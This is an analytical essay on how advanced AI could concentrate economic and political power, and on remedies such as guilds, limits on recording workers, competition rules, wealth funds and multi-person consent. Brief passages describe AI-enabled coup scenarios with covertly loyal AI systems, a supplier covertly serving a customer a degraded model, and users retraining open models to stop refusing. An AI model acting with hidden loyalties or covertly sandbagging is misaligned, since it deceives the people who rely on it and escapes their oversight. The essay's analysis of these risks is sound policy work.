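The Princeton researchers looked for political slant in ordinary use of ChatGPT. In the last days before the midterms, 160 users asked their own accounts the same election questions, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and then off. With memory on, answers leaned very slightly towards the user's own party. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. This slant gives the chatbot's owner no extra power, because it follows each user's politics. But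 it came from what the answers emphasised, which suggests that users would struggle to detect a deliberate slant of the same kind.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence so far that AI's success at persuading people in studies carries over to real politics. Campaigns and their supporters increased their spending on AI-generated political advertisements from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. However, these advertisements were mostly short films, some deliberately absurd, and very different from a long conversation with a well-informed model.

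Rival campaigns can also use the same AI models to persuade voters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. If all parties can use similar models, much of the effect should cancel out, but a party with exclusive use of a much better model would have a real advantage.

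### Governments that depend on a few suppliers

A government that lets its own experts go may be unable to manage without the company that replaced them. Suppose a tax authority used to spend $800 million a year on caseworkers and now pays $60 million for an AI service. If a second company would do the work for $70 million, plus $40 million to move the records, the first can demand at most $50 million extra in the first year. If there is no second company, the authority would have to hire and train thousands of people, and might fail to collect taxes properly in the meantime. The supplier could then ask for almost anything, and might prefer a building permit or a weaker safety rule to more money.

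Carvalho expects AI companies to gain the power to withhold labour from a whole country, much as a union does in a national strike. They could also punish a single firm or critic by cutting off access. They might even give a customer a deliberately worse model without the customer being able to prove it.

In 2026, though, the US government's power over AI companies was more visible than any power they had over it. Kommersant's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report, says that in June the administration required Anthropic to limit access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and later lifted the limits. The White House also reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives cybersecurity as the reason for halting Fable. A company with its offices, staff and data centres in the United States can't easily defy such an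 order.

Other governments have much less leverage. A foreign ministry that relied on Fable would have depended on both Anthropic and the US government, with no vote in what either decided.

The US government and American AI companies may also come to share interests. Officials have discussed taking stakes in the leading developers, and a government that owned shares in them would lose money by regulating them strictly. In September, six companies agreed at the White House to govern themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Infobae reports that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Ordinary regulation has continued, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents.

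Competition is the main protection against a supplier's threats. If several developers sell similar models, a government can depend heavily on AI without depending on any one company, and it can keep an open-weight model in reserve. Carvalho accepts that if advanced AI becomes cheap to build and run, countries could have their own systems and threats to cut them off would lose their force. But he thinks large companies selling products built on the models could still acquire considerable political power.

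### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Even a dictator needs other people to carry out his decisions. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can apply a cruel rule gently or deliberately lose the file. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government can't treat the public too badly if its police and soldiers come from the same families. Professionals can also limit a government's power. A government statistician can refuse to falsify a figure, and a lawyer can warn a journalist.

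AI could make it easier for a leader to abuse power by reducing the number of officials who must cooperate, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a president wants to use tax inspections to ruin newspapers that criticise him. The plan needs 200 officials, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or going public. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses or goes public is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. If software reduces the number of officials to ten, the chance rises to 82 per cent. AI that can select files and write convincing letters would be enough to make that reduction, and the government would be centralising decisions much as a café chain might.

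Real officials watch one another rather than deciding independently, so one refusal can encourage many, and fear can keep everyone quiet. Terrible governments have usually found enough people willing to work for them. Human refusal is therefore an unreliable check, though rulers have had to take it into account.

AI systems could also refuse, because developers can train them to reject unlawful orders. A model that did so consistently might be a better safeguard than 200 frightened officials. But 200 copies of one model will tend to make the same choice, so the safeguard would depend on who trained the model and whether the government could have it retrained.

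Davidson and colleagues take this reasoning to its extreme, identifying three things that would make a coup easier: an AI workforce loyal only to the people at the top of an institution, hidden loyalties that others would struggle to detect, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, so cheap tax advice doesn't make their scenario much more likely. The plotters would also need much better AI than everyone else, since a rival company, another part of the government or a foreign state with similar AI could resist them.

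Kulveit and colleagues also expect automating government to reduce petty corruption and make public services more efficient. Citizens might welcome both changes, and would then have little reason to notice that fewer people inside the government could refuse to cooperate.

The pressure on OpenAI's president, Brockman, over his political donations shows the same check within a company. Employees could influence him because he needed them. If AI had done most of the company's research, he would have had less reason to listen to them.

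### A tax base that rests less on wages

Suppose training a nurse costs a government $60,000 and she pays $150,000 more in tax over her career as a result. The government gains $90,000. If AI lowers her wages so far that she pays only $40,000 more, the government loses $20,000. It may still want nurses, but it no longer has a financial reason to train them.

Drago and Laine expect governments to replace the lost revenue by taxing AI companies and the firms that use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75 per cent. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' revenue begins to resemble that of oil states.

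Carvalho describes a more direct route to political power. Governments would lose income tax just as more people needed support. They would therefore have to negotiate with the AI companies, which would gain a say in what public money paid for.

Oil states have turned out very differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies that earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman spent heavily on public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could remove that fear.

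Democracies have resisted the resource curse better. Drago and Laine also cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway was one of these, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Some researchers doubt that a general curse exists. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian.

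Pensions are also evidence against the idea that governments look after only people who pay taxes. Retired people produce little taxable income, yet Carvalho himself regards American public pensions as politically impossible to abolish. Pensioners are safe because they vote, so the intelligence curse should be weakest in countries with free elections, unless one of the other channels has already damaged those elections.

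The comparison with oil also applies only to countries that have something to tax. If advisers in Portugal lose their work to an American model, much of the profit goes to the United States, and Carvalho notes that a company can move more of it to a tax haven by charging its local branches for intellectual property. Portugal would lose tax on wages without gaining much tax on AI, which would make it more like an oil importer than an exporter.

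### From wealth to rule

Voters, courts and parliaments would still have their legal powers. A majority could tax AI profits heavily, break up a company or require a human official to approve every tax inspection. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would use these powers in time. A country that insisted on human officials would pay more than its rivals for slower government. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion, which would help them grow further.

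Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that could stop it. They describe societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people have usually resisted technologies that threatened their way of life. The votes against data centres support him, since AI had become a major election issue long before it had replaced most workers. Jedlička doesn't promise that conflict will end well, but expects it to make the future less predictable, with some trends reversing and others changing abruptly.

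Rich groups also have conflicting interests. AI developers want high prices for their models, while the companies that use them want low ones. The two midterm networks spent millions of dollars opposing each other. But rivals over safety rules could unite against a tax on AI profits, so their disagreements protect the public more on some issues than on others.

Cheap expertise can also strengthen people who have had little access to it. A local reporter could have an AI agent read 40,000 pages of council contracts and list those awarded to a councillor's relatives. A tenant could prepare a proper appeal, and a small country that can't afford a team of trade lawyers could find a dangerous clause in a treaty. An open-weight model a few months behind the best would be good enough for most of this work. But the same tools would let companies and governments produce far more contracts, rules and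 legal arguments for others to read, so either side could end up with the advantage.

Knowing what is wrong with a contract also doesn't cancel it. The reporter's discovery matters if voters can remove the councillor, and the tenant's appeal matters if a judge is free to rule against the landlord. Where elections and courts work, cheap expertise helps people make more use of them. But it can't replace the power workers have when a government or employer can't function without them.

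## What could keep know-how and its gains widely held?

No single remedy would break every link between know-how and power. For example, paying tax advisers for what a model learns from them would not stop a president from misusing tax inspections. The table groups the main proposals by the link each would break and compares them with EU and American law at the end of 2026.

| Link | Proposed remedies | Law at the end of 2026 |
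|---|---|---|
| Capture | Payment or ownership rights, collective bargaining, limits on recording employees | EU privacy law restricts recording; neither the EU nor the US requires payment for ordinary know-how |
| Control of supply | Merger and competition rules, data portability, public AI, open-weight models | Both have merger rules, and the EU has some rights to move data |
| Gains | Taxes on capital or rents, public wealth funds, workers' ownership | Ordinary taxes on companies and shareholders |
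| Skills | Paid junior training, professional licensing | Licences for some professions, but no general duty to train juniors |
| Politics | Several people's consent to major state actions | No general rule |

### Paying for what experts contribute

A law could give workers a right over the know-how that software records from them. In the two-café example, which follows Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, central ownership raised headquarters' share by $62,000 a year and cut each manager's by $16,000. If each manager owned the record of her local knowledge, headquarters would have to buy it from her. Any price between $16,000 and $31,000 a year per manager would leave headquarters and both managers better off than they would be without a sale.

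Germany has a similar rule for inventions. An employer that claims an employee's patentable invention must pay her reasonable compensation. This rule would probably be harder to apply to AI models, because a patent describes one invention and names its inventor, while a model may combine a nurse's judgement with that of 10,000 others.

Copyright doesn't help much either, because it protects an adviser's written explanation of a tax relief but not her knowledge of when to use it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, but only because it had downloaded pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

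### Collective bargaining and the "capital singularity"

A single expert is in a weak position even if she has a right to payment, because the developer can buy similar know-how from someone else. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that people who produce information should negotiate with AI companies as a group. Their argument has four steps:

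1. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Producers get paid only if something limits copying or use, such as copyright or secrecy, or if a government funds them.
2. AI removes one of those limits, the difficulty of extracting useful insights from a mass of public information. A consultant who makes a living by spotting patterns in planning decisions loses her advantage when anyone's model can find them.
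3. Once everyone can understand the same information, the advantage goes to whoever has the money to act on it. Thousands of people might see how to make a cheaper battery, but only a few could pay for the factory.
4. Large pools of capital therefore earn more than small ones. Investors respond by combining their money and handing decisions to a few people or AI agents.

Vincent and colleagues call the extreme result a "capital singularity", in which one or very few actors hold most financial, informational and market power. They expect the winner to be dangerous, because an actor that put safety first would probably have lost the race. They also fear that people will stop contributing to open science and free software if their work mainly strengthens private capital. AI systems would then run short of fresh information and might improve more slowly.

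The fourth step is the weakest. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that large pools of capital have not always outperformed small ones, and offer no data showing that AI will change this. Hanson's history of firms that stayed smaller than Marx expected is evidence against their claim. In Imas and colleagues' model, however, a firm's size has no limit if AI agents learn to coordinate almost perfectly. The capital singularity is therefore possible and worth watching for, but it is not yet a reliable forecast.

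The proposal could be useful even if the singularity never comes. Members of a profession would pool their information in a trusted organisation, such as a guild, which would negotiate the price, the permitted uses and what the AI company must report. It would also try to prevent training on the information without permission. In the earlier example of 1,000 customs specialists, a developer paid 50 of them $1.5 million in total, and the profession then lost $60 million a year. A guild that represented all 1,000 could refuse any offer below $60 million a year.

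Songwriters have done something like this for more than a century. The American society ASCAP pools their rights and sells licences to broadcasters and venues. It has operated under a court order since 1941 because a group that sets prices for a whole trade can abuse its position.

The same concern is the main legal obstacle to guilds for AI training. American employees can form unions, but independent professionals who agree on a price risk prosecution as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to issue a safe harbour, a promise that such negotiations are lawful. They concede in a footnote that collective action could create unhealthy "labor cartel" conditions. A guild might, for instance, keep newcomers out or make advice unaffordable.

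A guild also has to prevent leaks. The customs developer needs only 50 specialists, so it could recruit retired members or train on a competitor's answers. Both sides also need to know what the information is worth, so Vincent and colleagues call for better ways to measure how particular data affect a model. Bargaining would probably work best for information that keeps changing and that outsiders can't easily get, such as new hospital cases. Bargaining can do little about know-how that models have already learned.

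### Limits on recording employees

Lawmakers could also stop employers from recording know-how. Meta's programme for recording its American employees' mouse movements and keystrokes shows how far EU and US law differ.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data, and generally bars companies from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. Meta therefore left its European staff out of its click-tracking tool. But according to The Next Web's *Meta's employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026), the tool also captured emails and chats that Europeans exchanged with American colleagues. A privacy lawyer quoted in Allwork.Space's *Meta's AI click tracking tool collects more employee data than initially disclosed* (2026) argued that people had written those messages to do their jobs, so feeding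 them to an AI model was incompatible with the original purpose. Meta told the Irish regulator that EU employees' data were not part of the tool's "primary purpose". The regulator had not opened a formal investigation by 1 June.

American workers have few protections against monitoring, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme*, so Meta could refuse to let its employees opt out of tracking. Employees gained more from protesting than from the law. More than 1,800 signed a petition, and in June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta said participation would be optional if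 the programme returned.

This was a victory, but the leak may have mattered as much as the petition. Meta's staff also had leverage because the company still needed their skills, and call-centre workers would have less. It is also unclear what Meta did with the recordings. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that a manager said in July that Meta had not used them to train its latest models, while its chief technology officer said they had been more useful than expected.

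Even EU law protects workers' privacy better than the value of their know-how, as Li Andersson, chair of the European Parliament's employment committee, points out in Carolan (2026), *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*. She argues that Meta wants its workers' pooled labour and has little interest in any individual's behaviour. If a company made its recordings truly anonymous, the GDPR would no longer apply to them, but a model could still learn the work from them. In December 2025 the Parliament voted 451 to 45 for proposals to limit automated hiring and firing and give workers a say in how employers use such systems. In May 2026 the European Commission was considering a law on the subject, along with changes that Andersson thinks would weaken existing data rights.

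A California bill, AB 2027, came closer to protecting know-how itself. GovBuddy's *AB 2027* (2026) shows that an early version covered any information about how a worker does her job. Legislators then narrowed the bill to personal information, which in California excludes data that no longer identify anyone. The amended bill would have banned employers from using such information to train AI to "replicate, automate, or replace" a worker's job. The penalty would have been up to $500 per worker per violation, a little over two days' pay for someone earning $60,000 a year, though workers could also have sued for damages.

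Business groups objected that California's AB 2027 would obstruct AI that helps workers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection partly agrees in *AB 2027* (2026), noting that automating a repetitive task can leave someone with more rewarding work. A later committee held the bill back on 14 May, so it did not pass, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2027* (2026).

California did enact other protections on 30 September. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had backed. From January 2027, employers may not use AI surveillance to infer people's emotions, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). They will also have to disclose when automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, and which tasks it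 is taking over. From July, when an employer relies mainly on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone, a person will have to corroborate the decision. These laws give workers more information and some protection from automated decisions, but they don't stop a company from recording workers' keystrokes to train a system to replace them.

### Keeping suppliers in competition

Competition authorities can block mergers, even when no company formally buys another. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's staff counted as a merger, but allowed it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

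Merger rules can't create the revenue needed to support more developers. If the market can support only three, stopping a fourth from selling itself may bankrupt it. Authorities could do more good by regulating how the remaining developers behave. For example, they could require a developer that sells its own tax software to offer its model to competing software makers on the same day and terms as its own tax team. This would prevent the kind of early access that Bun's creator had, but the rule would need exceptions for safety restrictions, such as OpenAI's on GPT-6 Cyber.

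Data portability makes it easier to leave a supplier. The GDPR lets people obtain personal data they have provided in a machine-readable form, and the EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch. Neither gives a café manager a general right to her branch's sales history, since those records mostly concern the business. Legislators could extend portability to franchisees and small firms, which would raise what a manager could earn without the chain. But a firm of pump fitters that took its own records elsewhere would still lose access to what its supplier had learned from 10,000 other pumps.

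Governments can also provide AI themselves. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model that anyone can use, though it was well behind the best commercial ones. Running a good open-weight model on public computers would cost a government far less than competing at the frontier, which would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Such a service could limit what companies charge for tax advice or translation. It would also give the government influence over what people read and hear, so it would need independent management and private alternatives.

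Governments protect open-weight models mainly by keeping them legal and sparing small developers the rules written for large ones. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk".

Open release also spreads dangerous abilities. In 2026, open models were roughly half a year behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If a closed model becomes able to break into hospital systems, defenders may have only about six months before anyone can download a similar one. Developers can't recall a model once it has been downloaded, and users can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

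A sensible compromise would protect open release for models that pass tests for dangerous abilities. But the same general improvements may make a model better at both tax law and cyberattacks. A strict limit could eventually leave open models too weak to keep prices down, while a loose one could allow a disaster. Vincent and colleagues add that open models alone will not spread power if closed models stay ahead, or if people need a lot of capital to profit from open ones.

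### Sharing the gains

A tax on rents should in theory do little economic damage, because owners would still supply the resource if they earned less from it. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent but lets them deduct their investments, and they continue to drill there.

AI rents are harder to identify. A developer's large profit may be the reward for an expensive training run that could have failed, and taxing all of it as rent would discourage future runs. Software profits are also easier to move abroad than an oil field. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15 per cent minimum tax for large multinationals, but in January 2026 governments exempted American groups from much of it. A broader tax on income from capital would apply to the gains whether they went to Anthropic, Nvidia or a tax firm's partners. It would also affect investments in housing and factories, which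 many workers depend on.

A public wealth fund would give citizens a share of the profits directly. The New Republic describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for a fund that would hold 50 per cent of the stock of the largest AI companies and pay every American a dividend. The payment per person would be

dividend = s × d × P / N

where s is the fund's share of the companies, d is the part of their profits that they pay out, P is their total annual profit, and N is the number of people.

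Suppose the companies earn $600 billion a year, a little over twice Nvidia's profit at its latest quarterly rate. They pay out half and reinvest the rest. The fund receives $150 billion, which gives 340 million Americans about $441 each. That would not replace a tax adviser's salary. The same money could pay $50,000 a year to 3 million people who had lost their jobs, if the government could identify them.

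To pay everyone $10,000 a year, the fund would need $3.4 trillion. Even if the companies paid out all their profits, they would have to earn $6.8 trillion, about a fifth of current US output. A dividend could therefore become a serious source of income only if AI profits grew enormously. People would also need it most then, which is a good argument for setting up the fund early.

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the payment in 2025 was $1,000. A government taking half the shares in existing companies would be a much bigger step. Shareholders would demand compensation, and investors who expected to lose half of their next company would put less money into it. The government would also gain much more power over the companies if its shares carried votes. Norway limits its sovereign wealth fund to 10 per cent of the voting shares in any one company. Non-voting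 shares would spread the income while leaving control with the present owners.

A national dividend also does not reach people in other countries. Portugal could not make an American AI developer hand over half its shares to support Portuguese tax advisers. It could buy shares at the market price, but it would have to find the money before AI reduced its tax revenue.

The New Republic argues that a dividend is not enough, because work also gives people an identity. It proposes that displaced workers own the systems that replace them. Millions of Americans already hold shares in their employers through company plans, but these plans usually buy them out when they leave. A worker replaced by AI would lose her stake just when it became valuable, unless the law let her keep it. Even if she kept it, her employer might not profit from AI. If competition passes the whole $250 saving on a tax return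 to customers, shares in the tax firm earn nothing extra. Workers would be safer with a small stake in the whole AI industry than a large one in their own employer.

The New Republic is also pessimistic about politics, arguing that AI scatters professionals before they see themselves as a group that could demand ownership. The campaign at Meta and the unions' success in California suggest that some workers can organise in time.

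### Keeping people in training

A training levy discourages employers from leaving training to their competitors. Every large employer pays into a fund, and those that train people get money back, so a firm that only recruits trained staff still pays part of the cost. After Britain introduced such a levy in 2017, many employers spent it on existing staff, and fewer young people started apprenticeships. A levy meant to preserve a profession should therefore pay only for new entrants. Governments can also fund training directly. In the United States, for example, Medicare helps hospitals pay to train junior doctors.

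Employers can also protect their investment by making trainees repay the cost of training if they leave early. California will restrict these "stay or pay" clauses in contracts signed from January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *California Governor Signs Array of Employment Bills, Vetoes Menopause Protected Category Bill* (2026). The restriction protects junior workers from being trapped by debt, but it also makes public support for training more important. Another bill, AB 2545, proposed a panel to advise California on keeping routes into expert jobs open.

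Professional licensing preserves demand for experts by requiring a qualified person to do or approve certain work. One of California's new laws bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. England is more permissive. In 2025 its legal regulator authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover debts, on condition that named solicitors remain responsible.

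Licensing can also protect incumbents at everyone else's expense. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that a licence was associated with about 18 per cent higher pay in the United States, and a 2015 White House review found that most studies showed no improvement in quality. If a lawyer has to draft every tenant's appeal, tenants who can't afford a lawyer may be unable to appeal. Licensing also doesn't guarantee that anyone trains the next generation, because a senior lawyer can sign an AI's draft without employing a junior. Regulators could address both problems by reserving only high-risk work for licensed people and requiring the firms that do it to take on trainees.

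### Requiring several people's consent

AI may let a ruler do without officials who could refuse an order, but the law can still require their agreement. This is a much stronger check if new officials are chosen at random for each case. Suppose three officials must approve every tax inspection of a news organisation, and a president wants to harass 40 of them. As in the earlier example, each official has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or going public. If the president can use the same three loyal officials every time, the chance that none of them refuses or goes public is 94 per cent. If the law requires three new officials, chosen at random, for each case, 120 have to cooperate and the chance falls to 9 per cent.

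Governments already use this idea in some areas. American forces follow a two-person rule when handling nuclear weapons, although the president alone can order their use. The EU's AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a match from some remote face-recognition systems before anyone acts on it, but allows exceptions for police and border control. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the group of rules that includes this one.

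Extra approvals slow a government down in an emergency, and officials can use them to obstruct a policy that voters chose. They make most sense for actions that are hard to reverse or easy to abuse, such as arrests, mass surveillance and the use of force. Legislatures would have to write the rules, and courts would have to enforce them against the people who control the AI. A government that already dominated both could ignore the rules, so a country has to adopt them while its institutions still work.

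### The frontier-AI laws and the White House accord

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but they mainly concern accidents and misuse. California's SB 53, the only one already in force, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

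None of the three limits a developer's market share or gives workers a claim on its profits. SB 53 does address concentration in one way, by creating a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would be open to researchers and smaller developers. The whistleblower protections could also help expose a developer that secretly used its models for political ends. Because the main duties fall on large companies, they shouldn't do much to keep small competitors out.

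The White House accord of September 2026 does even less about concentration. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. All four concern whether models are safe and secure. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year.

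The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Shared standards could keep companies from neglecting safety to compete with each other, but smaller competitors may later have to follow rules that the six largest companies wrote for themselves.
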